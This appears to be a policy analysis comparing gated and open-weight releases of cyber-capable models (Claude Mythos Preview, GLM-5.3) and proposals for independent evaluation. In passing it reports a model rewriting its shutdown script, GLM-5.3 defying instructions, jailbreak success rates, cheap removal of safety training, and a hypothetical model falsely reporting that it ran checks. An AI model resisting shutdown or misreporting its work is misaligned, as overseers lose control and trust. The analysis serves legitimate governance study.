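In 2026 two companies released models with similar hacking abilities under opposite policies. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to partners it had chosen, while Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 two weeks after announcing the model. If gating concentrates the power to evaluate models, outsiders should have found it harder to learn what Mythos Preview could do. If open release removes safeguards that matter, attacks should have increased after Z.AI published the weights. The evidence on the first point is fairly clear, but the evidence on attacks is much weaker because victims rarely know which model the attacker used.

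### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release, according to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). People worried about its ability to build exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw in software. Earlier models could already find serious flaws. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* explains that Mythos might find five in the same program and combine them into a single, more dangerous attack.

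Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which INL, a US national laboratory, describes as an emergency coalition of major technology and security firms. The members used it to look for flaws in critical software, and by Anthropic's count they found more than 10,000. The aim was to give these defenders a head start before attackers had similar models.

Starting with major firms made sense, because a fix to a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs the fix. But Anthropic also decided which defenders could use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software. A small team maintaining a free program had to hope that a member would examine it.

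Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor told Platformer that Glasswing was "really necessary" and that he expected open-weight models to catch up in about six months. Z.AI published GLM-5.3 after 143 days, or a little under five months, so his estimate was slightly too long.

Outsiders had trouble working out how good Mythos Preview was at hacking, and some thought it was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that there were two versions of Mythos Preview, and that some of the published results came from the earlier one, which was close to GPT-5.5. The April version was much better at building exploits, but several of the tests were too easy to show the difference between it and GPT-5.5.

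Critics of gating predict this kind of confusion when a developer controls which version people test, although here it made the model look less dangerous than it was. AISI helped correct the mistake by testing the April version, which a university without an invitation could not have done.

In June, two commentators argued that restricting such models was the wrong priority. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that gated releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies and divert money and attention from repairing vulnerable systems. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued that open models were improving too quickly for the restrictions to matter. Uren was right that the restrictions would not matter for long, but a delay of several months is still useful if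 defenders repair important software in that time.

### Two weeks of restricted weights

Z.AI, known in China as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August. The company built it by training GLM-5.2 much further. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists an "Emergent Cyber Capability" and says the ability developed faster than Z.AI had expected. "Emergent" is a slightly odd word for it, because Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.AI had specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company must therefore have expected some improvement, though the size of it may have been a surprise.

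Z.AI said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. 杨 (2026), in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3*, reports that the company wanted to limit the model's potential for attack as far as possible while preserving its value for defence. 杨 also reports that subscribers to Z.AI's programming service could use GLM-5.3 from the first day. The delay therefore restricted access to the weights much more than it restricted use of the model.

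The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI said it had added three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals carry over to downloaded copies.

The weights came out on 28 August. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported the next day that the company had announced the release the previous evening, and the German report *GLM-5.3* (KIberblick, 2026) gives the same date. The release date left ten working days for the evaluation, half the minimum given in the EU's code of practice for most tests.

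Z.AI released the weights under its own licence, which allows people to run the model locally, fine-tune it and use it commercially. 凤凰网 reports that the licence requires a safety review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. The review might make a large cloud company more careful, but it does not stop a criminal group from misusing a private copy.

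DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, showed 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month. Far fewer people probably ran it, because one user may download a model many times and the hardware is expensive. KIberblick puts the minimum memory at 217 gigabytes, which is too much for an ordinary laptop but available on a rented server.

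### How similar their abilities are

Z.AI published its own scores for GLM-5.3 alongside those of other models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards working attacks on 41 flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
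| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Tasks completed out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

By these figures, GLM-5.3 was as good as the leading American models at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into attacks. The table leaves out Mythos Preview, which had scored 57.2% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July evaluation. That is close to the 54.4% Z.AI reported for GLM-5.3, though different set-ups can shift such scores by a few points.

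Anthropic compared the two models directly in a study it published on 29 September. GLM-5.3 built full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. The difference of 1.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so chance could easily account for it. But the test does not prove that the models are equal. On a 95% interval, Mythos Preview could be anywhere from three points worse to six points better, and a six-point lead would make its success rate about one and a half times that of GLM-5.3. If several attempts used the same flaw, the uncertainty is larger still.

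Anthropic was judging a competitor. It sells access to closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments see a free Chinese rival as dangerous. The study also makes Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview look wise. But Anthropic also had an incentive to avoid this finding, because a company does not usually like to tell customers that a free model nearly matches one of its own.

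Others have been able to check the claims about GLM-5.3 because its weights are public. CAISI published an assessment on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic's study, in which Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's assessment as calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October and found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That result agrees with Z.AI's own scores on ExploitBench.

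The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3's published weights in October on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best performance Irregular had recorded from an openly available model, though it trailed the leading models. According to Pogorelec, Irregular first saw a similar progression in closed models with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

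Irregular also found that high scores can partly reflect a model's memory of public code. In a separate test, its researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. Remembering the original program makes changes easier to spot, an advantage the model would not have with a company's private code. Irregular had seen closed models reconstruct code from memory too, so the comparison with Mythos Preview may still be fair.

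GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code after the researchers told it not to, and used the code to reach correct answers. A security team that uses the model for defence therefore cannot assume it will follow instructions. This is a fault in how the model tends to behave, and Irregular could have missed it by checking only whether the answers were right.

The two models are probably less similar in overall hacking ability than they were in Anthropic's test. In Barry's comparison, which combines many tests, open models were six to seven months behind closed ones. With that lag, GLM-5.3 in August would match closed models from early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

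Anyone who wanted to repeat Anthropic's comparison would still need access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic decided who got it, so the critics of gating have a good case on this point. Z.AI, by contrast, could not stop a competitor, two governments and a security firm from examining GLM-5.3.

However, the tests of GLM-5.3 all came too late to affect its release. CAISI published its assessment 20 days after Z.AI released the weights, and Irregular published its own after about two months. Only Z.AI and its partners could have found a reason not to release the model.

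### GLM-5.3's safeguards

Fasano and colleagues also tried to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic's interest as a competitor matters more here than in the count of exploits, because Anthropic chose which techniques to try and knows its own safeguards far better than an outsider would. Techniques it didn't try may work against Claude. But GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, which points to the same conclusion.

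Since a skilled attacker could retrain a copy of GLM-5.3 anyway, the percentages mainly show that its refusals offer little protection against unskilled attackers.

They also raise doubts about what Z.AI achieved in its two weeks. The company wanted to limit the model's potential use in attacks, yet a month after publication simple techniques could overcome the model's refusals. Nobody outside Z.AI can tell whether the refusals were even weaker on 14 August, so the delay may have helped a little. Z.AI may also have put most of the work into the filters and monitoring on its own service rather than into the model.

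### Whether serious attacks followed

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks people exaggerated the danger. He had been sceptical since April, when Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* discussed what an open model as capable as Mythos would mean. But he conceded that attacks on computer systems were a more tangible risk than earlier worries about open models, such as those about biology.

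On 6 October, in *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, Lambert argued that events had begun to settle the question. He said GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that made people fear Mythos, yet more than a month after Z.AI published the weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have led to more security incidents, but that they would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends rather than a new kind of disaster.

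Lambert was right to ask the people who issued warnings to compare them with what happened. One of his examples is the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. But Anthropic had said only that the effects "could be severe" if such abilities spread, which is hard to prove wrong. Lambert acknowledges the criticism that AI researchers never predicted a true disaster, though he thinks many people heard their warnings that way.

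A month is also too short to draw a confident conclusion. Attackers need time to learn how to use a new model, choose targets and break into them, and victims may not discover a theft for months, let alone trace it to a particular model.

By late October, people were calling the month "Black October" because researchers had disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software. In a follow-up on 30 October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his earlier view but admitted he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word when companies were being forced to make an expensive change in how they maintain their software.

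The number of disclosures is ambiguous evidence. A defender who uses AI to find a flaw, reports it and repairs it adds to the total, as an attack does. Lambert also points out that a flaw is only one step towards causing harm, because the attacker still has to reach a victim and get something valuable. But each disclosure alerts attackers, so software that hasn't been updated becomes more dangerous for a while.

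Two governments later issued warnings that are harder to reconcile with Lambert's observation that little had changed. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Newsweek reported that on 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

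Neither warning is good evidence against GLM-5.3 in particular. The NCSC said that attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold model access. GLM-5.3 fits that description, but so do many other models, and it is unclear whether the attackers used GLM-5.3. The FBI's warning also concerned AI-enabled attacks in general.

The timing fits, since the rise began soon after 28 August, but there are other possible explanations. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3 a month earlier. Axios reports that researchers at the company Dream found in August, before GLM-5.3's weights were public, that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Resold access is also a failure of gating rather than of open release.

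Long lists of incidents do not settle the matter either. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 30 November 2026) lists incidents from the preceding weeks, including the loss of $6.34 billion in assets at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and breaches at several software companies. But it also includes a Microsoft outage and a router upgrade that stopped flights, and it does not identify any model that attackers used.

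The NCSC also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen. This is close to the acceleration Lambert predicted. The NCSC's assessment is less reassuring for organisations with poor security, which may previously have escaped attack only because attacking them took too much effort.

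### What defenders gained

Z.AI presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restrictions on Mythos. It argued that advanced tools for defence should be available to small security teams and free software maintainers, not left to a few closed-model companies. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.AI, by its own count, had already found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some about 40 years old. Z.AI worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security firms including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Some of the flaws were in Android, Windows and macOS.

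The accounts differ on how serious the flaws were. SC Media describes 1,097 as medium to high severity, but Axios says Z.AI considered more than 1,000 critical or high. If SC Media is right, many of the 1,097 may have been only medium severity.

Z.AI announced this count on 14 August, before anyone could download the weights. Finding these flaws was therefore a benefit of giving a capable model to selected partners, as Anthropic also did with Glasswing. The count does not show what defenders gained from the open release. Measuring that would require counting the flaws that people found and repaired with their own copies after 28 August, and people who run a model privately do not have to report what they find.

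| | Claude Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 7 April 2026 | 14 August 2026 |
| Who could use it | Partners in Project Glasswing | Partners and subscribers at first, then anyone with a copy |
| Flaws found, by the developer's count | More than 10,000 | 2,436 |
| Who found them | Partners Anthropic had admitted | Z.AI and its partners, before the weights came out |
| Who could test it without permission | Nobody | Anyone with the hardware and skill, from 28 August |
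| Could the developer withdraw it? | Yes | Only from its own service |

The table does not establish that Glasswing did four times as much good, because the two groups searched different software for different lengths of time and may have counted flaws differently. Some flaws may also appear in both totals. More importantly, a flaw remains dangerous until somebody writes a fix and users install it, and neither total measures how often that happened.

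The best-documented benefit to a defender comes from an older model, GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face's staff used to investigate a break-in at the company after hosted models declined to help. GLM-5.2 was less than half as good at building exploits as GLM-5.3, so the case is a good argument for having capable open models but a weaker one for publishing GLM-5.3.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the abilities available to malicious people, but add that the same abilities can help people secure their own systems. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more depends partly on who acts faster. An attacker needs only one flaw that a hospital hasn't repaired, so the hospital has to repair all the important ones first.

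### What the comparison cannot show

Lambert's claim about April is difficult to test with what happened in September. By the time Z.AI published GLM-5.3, Glasswing's members had been using Mythos Preview for up to 143 days. The quiet first month would be evidence that gated access worked if they had repaired many of the flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited, but evidence that people exaggerated the danger if they had repaired few. The total of 10,000 flaws is compatible with either explanation.

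The comparison also cannot separate the effect of publishing weights from the effect of weak safeguards, so its results may not hold for other open releases. Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws and then published it with refusals that simple techniques could defeat. Another developer might have removed material about attacks from the training data first, as Moonshot later did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A longer delay by Z.AI might have achieved little. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and AISI found it about as good as Mythos 5 in simulated attacks. If Z.AI had withheld its weights until then, defenders would have had at most another 68 days before attackers could download a model at least as capable. The marginal risk of Z.AI's earlier release depends on how Moonshot would have responded to a delay. Moonshot might have followed Z.AI's example and waited too, or published sooner to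 get ahead of a rival.

Finally, both models raised concern because of what they could do to software. A company that learns of a software flaw can often fix it within days or weeks, and Glasswing relied on this. Nobody can protect people against a new disease by sending out an update, so even if GLM-5.3 turns out to have done little harm, that would be weak evidence that a developer could safely publish a model capable of helping novices make a biological weapon.

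## Arrangements meant to answer both objections

Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, picked the partners who tested the model and decided alone to publish it. A developer could instead keep its safeguards in place during testing while someone else picks the testers or decides on release. Companies and researchers have proposed several such arrangements, which differ in who chooses the evaluators, what they test and who decides on release. Each leaves at least one of the two objections partly unanswered.

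### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on dangerous models. The company says it will keep publishing weights, but a model now needs separate approvals for DeepSeek's hosted service and for open release.

DeepSeek tests for four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's evaluators ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given form of release reduce the risk enough. For open weights, they test with provider-side safeguards off. They then compare the model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones.

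| Level | How the model compares in one area of risk | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | An analysis of how close the model comes to DeepSeek's "red lines", safeguards that preferably last after release, consideration of a phased release, and approval by a committee |
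| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | The committee's approval, and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek sets the level separately for each area. This is sensible because a model with mediocre general scores may still be unusually good at hacking. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

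An internal committee decides on L2 and L3 models. Its seven or more members come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it may invite outside experts when necessary (Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*). DeepSeek also keeps the staff who test models separate from the staff who release them. This may stop a product manager from pressuring a tester, but both groups still work for a company that wants to release models. 刘 (2026) writes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

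DeepSeek promises that each model card will summarise the test results, including any from outside evaluators, and give the reasons for the release. But it relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and it does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models (*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*). Readers of a model card could therefore learn that an L3 model has a safety margin without learning how DeepSeek measured it. CAISI or anyone else could repeat the tests on the published weights and show that DeepSeek had chosen the wrong level, but people would already have copies of the model.

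### A threshold that moves

Because DeepSeek defines its levels by comparison with other companies' models, a model's level can change even if the model doesn't. If DeepSeek had finished a model in July 2026 that was as good at hacking as Mythos 5, it would presumably have been L3. By December, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly caught up with Mythos 5, and closed models such as GPT-6 Astra had moved further ahead, so DeepSeek's model would now probably be L2. Once somebody published a better open model, DeepSeek's would drop to L1 and no longer need the committee's approval.

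The fall from L2 to L1 is fairly easy to defend, because another release adds little risk if attackers can already download something better. The fall from L3 to L2 is harder to justify, because it can happen when a closed company improves its own model. Attackers can use that model only by getting past its filters and avoiding bans, so its improvement does not make DeepSeek's weights any safer to publish. DeepSeek would still compare an L2 model with its red lines but would no longer have to document a safety margin.

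The rule also gives the least careful developer some influence over the others. Whenever a company with no such policy publishes a stronger model, the threshold for L2 rises for every developer that uses DeepSeek's method. 程 reports that DeepSeek will record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution, which should at least make a series of small increases visible. It is unclear how much weight the committee will give the cumulative figure.

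A relative standard also works poorly for faults that many models share. Based on Concordia AI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro would probably be L1, although it often rewrote its shutdown script when it had no guardrails. If rival open models did the same, the comparison would give DeepSeek no reason to raise the level. Its evaluators also assess a model's tendencies, so they could still object on that ground.

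Measuring the closed models may also be difficult. DeepSeek has to test them from outside, and refusals can hide their capabilities, as SaferAI found when it tried to test Claude Opus 4.7. Underestimating closed models would make DeepSeek's policy stricter, because its own models would reach L3 sooner. Underestimating its own models is more dangerous, and could easily happen if DeepSeek tests them without first retraining them as an attacker would.

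### Openness in proportion to demonstrated safety

Özcan and colleagues complain that one company can decide a model is too dangerous to publish while another freely publishes one just as capable. They want government safety institutes, rather than individual companies, to define the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. A developer could show that a model was below a threshold by presenting a safety case, which states precise claims about the model's safety, the evidence for them and the argument connecting the two.

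Under this scheme, most models would stay open. Scientifically valuable models above the threshold would go only to researchers with verified credentials, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to its health data. Other researchers could use these models in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they could run them without getting the weights.

The comparison with health data is only partly reassuring. A university that passes on Biobank records can lose its access, and the same threat could make researchers careful with weights. But one careless or dishonest recipient can make a model public permanently. A sandbox is safer because its operator can close it. But if the developer runs it, the developer again controls what researchers can do. A safety institute or a group of universities could run the sandbox instead, provided the developer trusted them with the weights.

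Özcan and colleagues would keep a model closed until there was credible evidence that its risks were manageable. This reverses the burden of proof in the AI Frontiers essay, which would let a government restrict an open model only on good evidence of danger. Tests can find dangerous abilities but can never prove that none remain, so release under the Özcan proposal would depend largely on how many tests the institutes considered enough. The researchers accept that some models may be too capable for any safe tier and that most of the world might then never get them.

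The institutes are also not ready for this role. Özcan and colleagues note that the institutes have different priorities, as Britain's concentrates on the most advanced models and Singapore's more on particular applications. CAISI and AISI have no power to demand a model for testing, and neither can enforce a threshold against a developer in another country.

### Staged testing behind an API

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for a developer to learn about open release before committing to it. The developer offers a small version of the model through an API, watches how people use and misuse it, and adds any necessary safeguards before offering a larger version. Unlike the versions of GPT-2, every version stays on the developer's servers until the process ends.

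Seger and colleagues regard a developer's need to add many safeguards between stages as a strong sign that people would misuse the open weights, because they could get around all of those safeguards. A company that has repeatedly rewritten its filters and closed many accounts may now have a service that is rarely misused, but it has also learned what people would try with an unfiltered copy.

This evidence is more useful as a warning than as reassurance, because a trial without incidents reveals little about what would happen after publication. Attackers who know the developer is watching may wait for the weights, and API customers usually cannot retrain the model as they like. Seger and colleagues partly address this by insisting that red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, be able to fine-tune it before an open release.

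A developer that stages its release alone can also lose customers to competitors, and people who would benefit from the model have to wait. Seger and colleagues suggest that regulation could impose the same process on the whole industry. They also think that some models that are too dangerous to publish at first may become safe to publish later, as society gets better at coping with misuse.

### Regulators in charge of access

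The proposals so far mostly let the developer control access. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would have regulators control it instead. They sort models into three tiers. Models for learning would be open to everyone, including anonymous users. Models for research and development would require registration and identity checks that become stricter as the models become more capable. The most capable models would be available only to vetted organisations, with every use recorded, and nobody could publish the models' weights.

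A regulator would assign the tier on four grounds: the model's capability, how far it can act without supervision, how serious the consequences are in the field where people use it, and a combined measure of its declared purpose and demonstrated safety. The model would go into the highest tier that any of these indicates. For example, a biology model that can help design pathogens would belong in the third tier, even if its developer offered it for teaching, a purpose that suggests the first.

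Toh and Jain would set the boundary below the top tier mainly by testing for dangerous abilities. This should make the boundary steadier than DeepSeek's, though they also describe the top tier as "at or near the frontier", and the frontier would move. Their main argument against publishing the weights of top-tier models is that a safety test covers only the version tested. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200. A regulator might approve a model and then find thousands of people running altered copies that would have failed the test.

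Regulator-run tiers would take several decisions away from developers, but someone would still have to make them. In the United States, the director of the NSA already decides which models are covered, under rules that the government will not publish. Toh and Jain propose a more open arrangement, in which a standards body publishes its criteria, the evidence each tier requires and the conditions of access. They compare it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. A weakness in this comparison is that a model still works if its developer ignores the access tiers, whereas a device that doesn't follow internet standards may be unable to communicate with other devices, which gives its maker a reason to follow them.

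Toh and Jain concede that weights leak, that some developers will publish regardless, and that restricting the best models concentrates capability in fewer hands. They would require access for auditors and red-teamers in the upper two tiers, which would make the power to evaluate models somewhat less concentrated. But the regulator could still refuse an auditor, who would then be no better off than if a company had refused.

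| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluators | What they test | Who decides on release | Which objection remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's levels | DeepSeek | Four areas of risk, with provider-side safeguards off | A committee of DeepSeek's staff | The developer keeps most of the evaluation power |
| Openness by demonstrated safety | Safety institutes set the methods, but the developer may still pick the testers | Specific threats, against common thresholds | The developer, unless governments enforce the thresholds | Downloads by approved researchers can leak |
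| Staged testing | Ideally an independent body | Real use at each stage, and hostile fine-tuning | The developer, with government oversight when the stakes are high | A quiet trial is weak evidence that open weights will be safe |
| Regulator-run tiers | A regulator or certifying body | Capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety | The regulator | Officials may be as secretive as companies |

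### Changing who evaluates

Each of these arrangements could be combined with rules about the evaluators. The most direct rule is to have a third party choose them. The staged release board proposed in 2021 would have done this, and Seger and colleagues also call for "independently selected" auditors, because a company that picks its own auditor might look for a "friendly" one. Neither the EU code nor the Illinois law on annual audits gives the choice to a third party.

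A selecting body would need to know who is independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Lead auditors would have no direct stake in the companies they audit, which would exclude many experts on the most advanced AI because they own shares in the companies that make it. Someone who had recently left a developer could still help as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. This seems a reasonable compromise, because the auditors could use that person's knowledge without giving them control of the conclusions.

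Having a third-party board select evaluators transfers the power to choose them from the companies to the board. If the board's members come from the same circles as the companies' safety staff, they may choose the same few evaluators. Seger and colleagues suggest that members of the public chosen by lot could sit on companies' oversight boards. Such a board might be more likely to ask why nobody was studying conversations with distressed people, though it would need expert advice to judge whether an applicant could do the work.

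The choice of evaluators also affects what they get to see. Seger and colleagues warn of "independence by permissions", in which researchers do good, honest work but the developer steers that work through the access it allows. A researcher may not know what to ask for, because only the developer knows which parts of the model look suspicious. Seger and colleagues propose that a body with members from several sectors decide who gets access and how deep it goes. In 2023 they suggested that Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce might take on this role. The taskforce became AISI, which instead evaluates models and has to ask companies for access itself.

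Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators, so a harsh report would not cost an evaluator its fee. Anthropic has spoken in favour of the idea, but it seems to be only a proposal for tests of AI models. It would also do little by itself, because evaluators would still need developers to give them access and could still worry about not being invited back.

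More progress has been made on a right to publish, which METR, Concordia AI and evaluators under the EU code all have in some form. This right can greatly reduce the chance that a serious fault goes unreported. In the earlier example, three evaluators each missed a serious fault 30% of the time, so a developer that chose which reports to publish had a 66% chance of getting at least one clean report. If all three must publish, the chance that none of them reports the fault is 0.3³, or under 3%.

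No one has yet combined the right to publish freely with everything else an evaluator needs. Concordia AI could publish freely but had only black-box access, while METR had deep access but Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence. Seger and colleagues propose a partial solution in which an auditor that cannot publish its report could give it to a government overseer, and the developer would have to respond to the findings. The overseer could then check whether the hidden evidence supported the conclusion. The public would have to trust the overseer, but that may be easier than trusting a company to redact a report about itself.

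Appeals against refusal are the least developed of these ideas. Longpre and colleagues proposed appeals for researchers whose accounts a company had closed, and the body suggested by Seger and colleagues could hear complaints from people who were never given access. Nobody seems to have tried a formal appeal process for evaluators. It would need a short deadline, since a decision after the launch would come too late. It would also need a way to choose between applicants when a company cannot support them all, perhaps by favouring those who want to test something nobody else is testing.

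Bounties are a cheaper way to involve outsiders. A developer offers rewards for newly discovered safety problems and does not vet the people who look for them. According to Seger and colleagues, an early OpenAI trial offered $20,000 in API prizes and drew more than 1,500 submissions, but the submissions revealed little that the company's own testers had missed. Participants could only use ChatGPT from the outside, so the result is better evidence of what people can find with such limited access than of what outsiders can find in general.

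### One model, four arrangements

The hypothetical model described earlier can write attacks on hospital software, falsely reports running checks in one of every 200 long tasks, and sometimes discourages distressed people from seeking help. Suppose it also gives wrong doses for some medicines when people ask in Swahili. The company can release the model in four ways.

**Developer-only gating.** The company's own staff test the model for 30 days and then launch it as a hosted service. They find that it can write attacks, so they strengthen the filters. They also run 600 long tasks, in which they should see about three false reports. They miss the fault in the conversations because none of them are clinicians. The company publishes a summary that mentions the attacks but leaves out the false reports. Users may eventually notice the other two faults, and the company can then correct the model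 for everyone within days.

**Gating with independently chosen evaluators.** A board admits the university clinic, the security firm and the non-profit for the same 30 days, with the safeguards off, and rules on redactions. The clinic finds the fault in the conversations before anyone is hurt. Each organisation runs 600 long tasks, so together they should see about nine false reports, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.01%. The company retrains the model to correct both faults and keeps its filters against attacks. The public reads about all three faults, without the details an attacker would want. None of the organisations tests doses in Swahili, because nobody thought of it.

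Under **delayed open weights**, the company goes through the same independent tests but publishes the corrected weights after 60 days. Until then, hospital software suppliers can use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. With the illustrative rates in Commey's model, a 60-day head start has about a 31% chance of being long enough for a typical defender. The evaluators also retrain a copy and report that an attacker could remove its refusals. After publication, fifty outside groups test the model on their own machines, and one of them discovers the wrong doses.

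With **immediate open weights**, the company publishes the original weights on the first day. The same fifty groups start work 60 days earlier than with the delay. If each runs 100 long tasks, they should see about 25 false reports in total, though a group that sees only one may dismiss it as an accident unless the groups compare results. The clinic can test the conversations if it finds the money. Somebody discovers the wrong doses two months sooner. But attackers get the model on the same day as the hospitals' suppliers, and every copy already contains the faults.

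| Arrangement | What people know at release | Who can investigate further | What the company can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-only gating | The company knows two faults and the public knows one | The company, and customers from the outside | It can correct or withdraw the model for everyone |
| Independently chosen evaluators | The company, the evaluators and the public know three faults | The evaluators, anyone else the board admits, and customers from the outside | The same |
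| Delayed open weights | The same three, and how easily an attacker can remove the refusals | Anyone with the hardware and skill | Before release, everything; afterwards, only its own service and later versions |
| Immediate open weights | Whatever the company already knew | Anyone with the hardware and skill, from the first day | Only its own service and later versions |

In this example, independently chosen evaluators improve on developer-only gating with little loss of safety. They find more and tell the public more, and the company can still withdraw the model. The company loses control over its publicity and has to support three organisations for a month. It could still launch the model against the evaluators' advice, unless a law or a contract gave somebody else the power to stop it.

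Choosing between continued gating and delayed open weights is harder. Open weights lead to the discovery of the wrong doses, which could matter a great deal to Swahili speakers, and let hospitals run the model on their own machines. They also give attackers a permanent copy of a tool that can break into hospital software. The company has a strong case for publishing if attackers can already download a model that is just as good at this. Otherwise, it has a strong case for keeping the model gated until more hospitals have repaired their software. The outcome would also be different if the board had admitted a Swahili-speaking pharmacist.

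A company that keeps the model gated can still publish the weights later, but it may never do so if the hosted service makes money. The board could set a date, perhaps six months after launch, by which the company must either publish the weights or give the evaluators its reasons for waiting.
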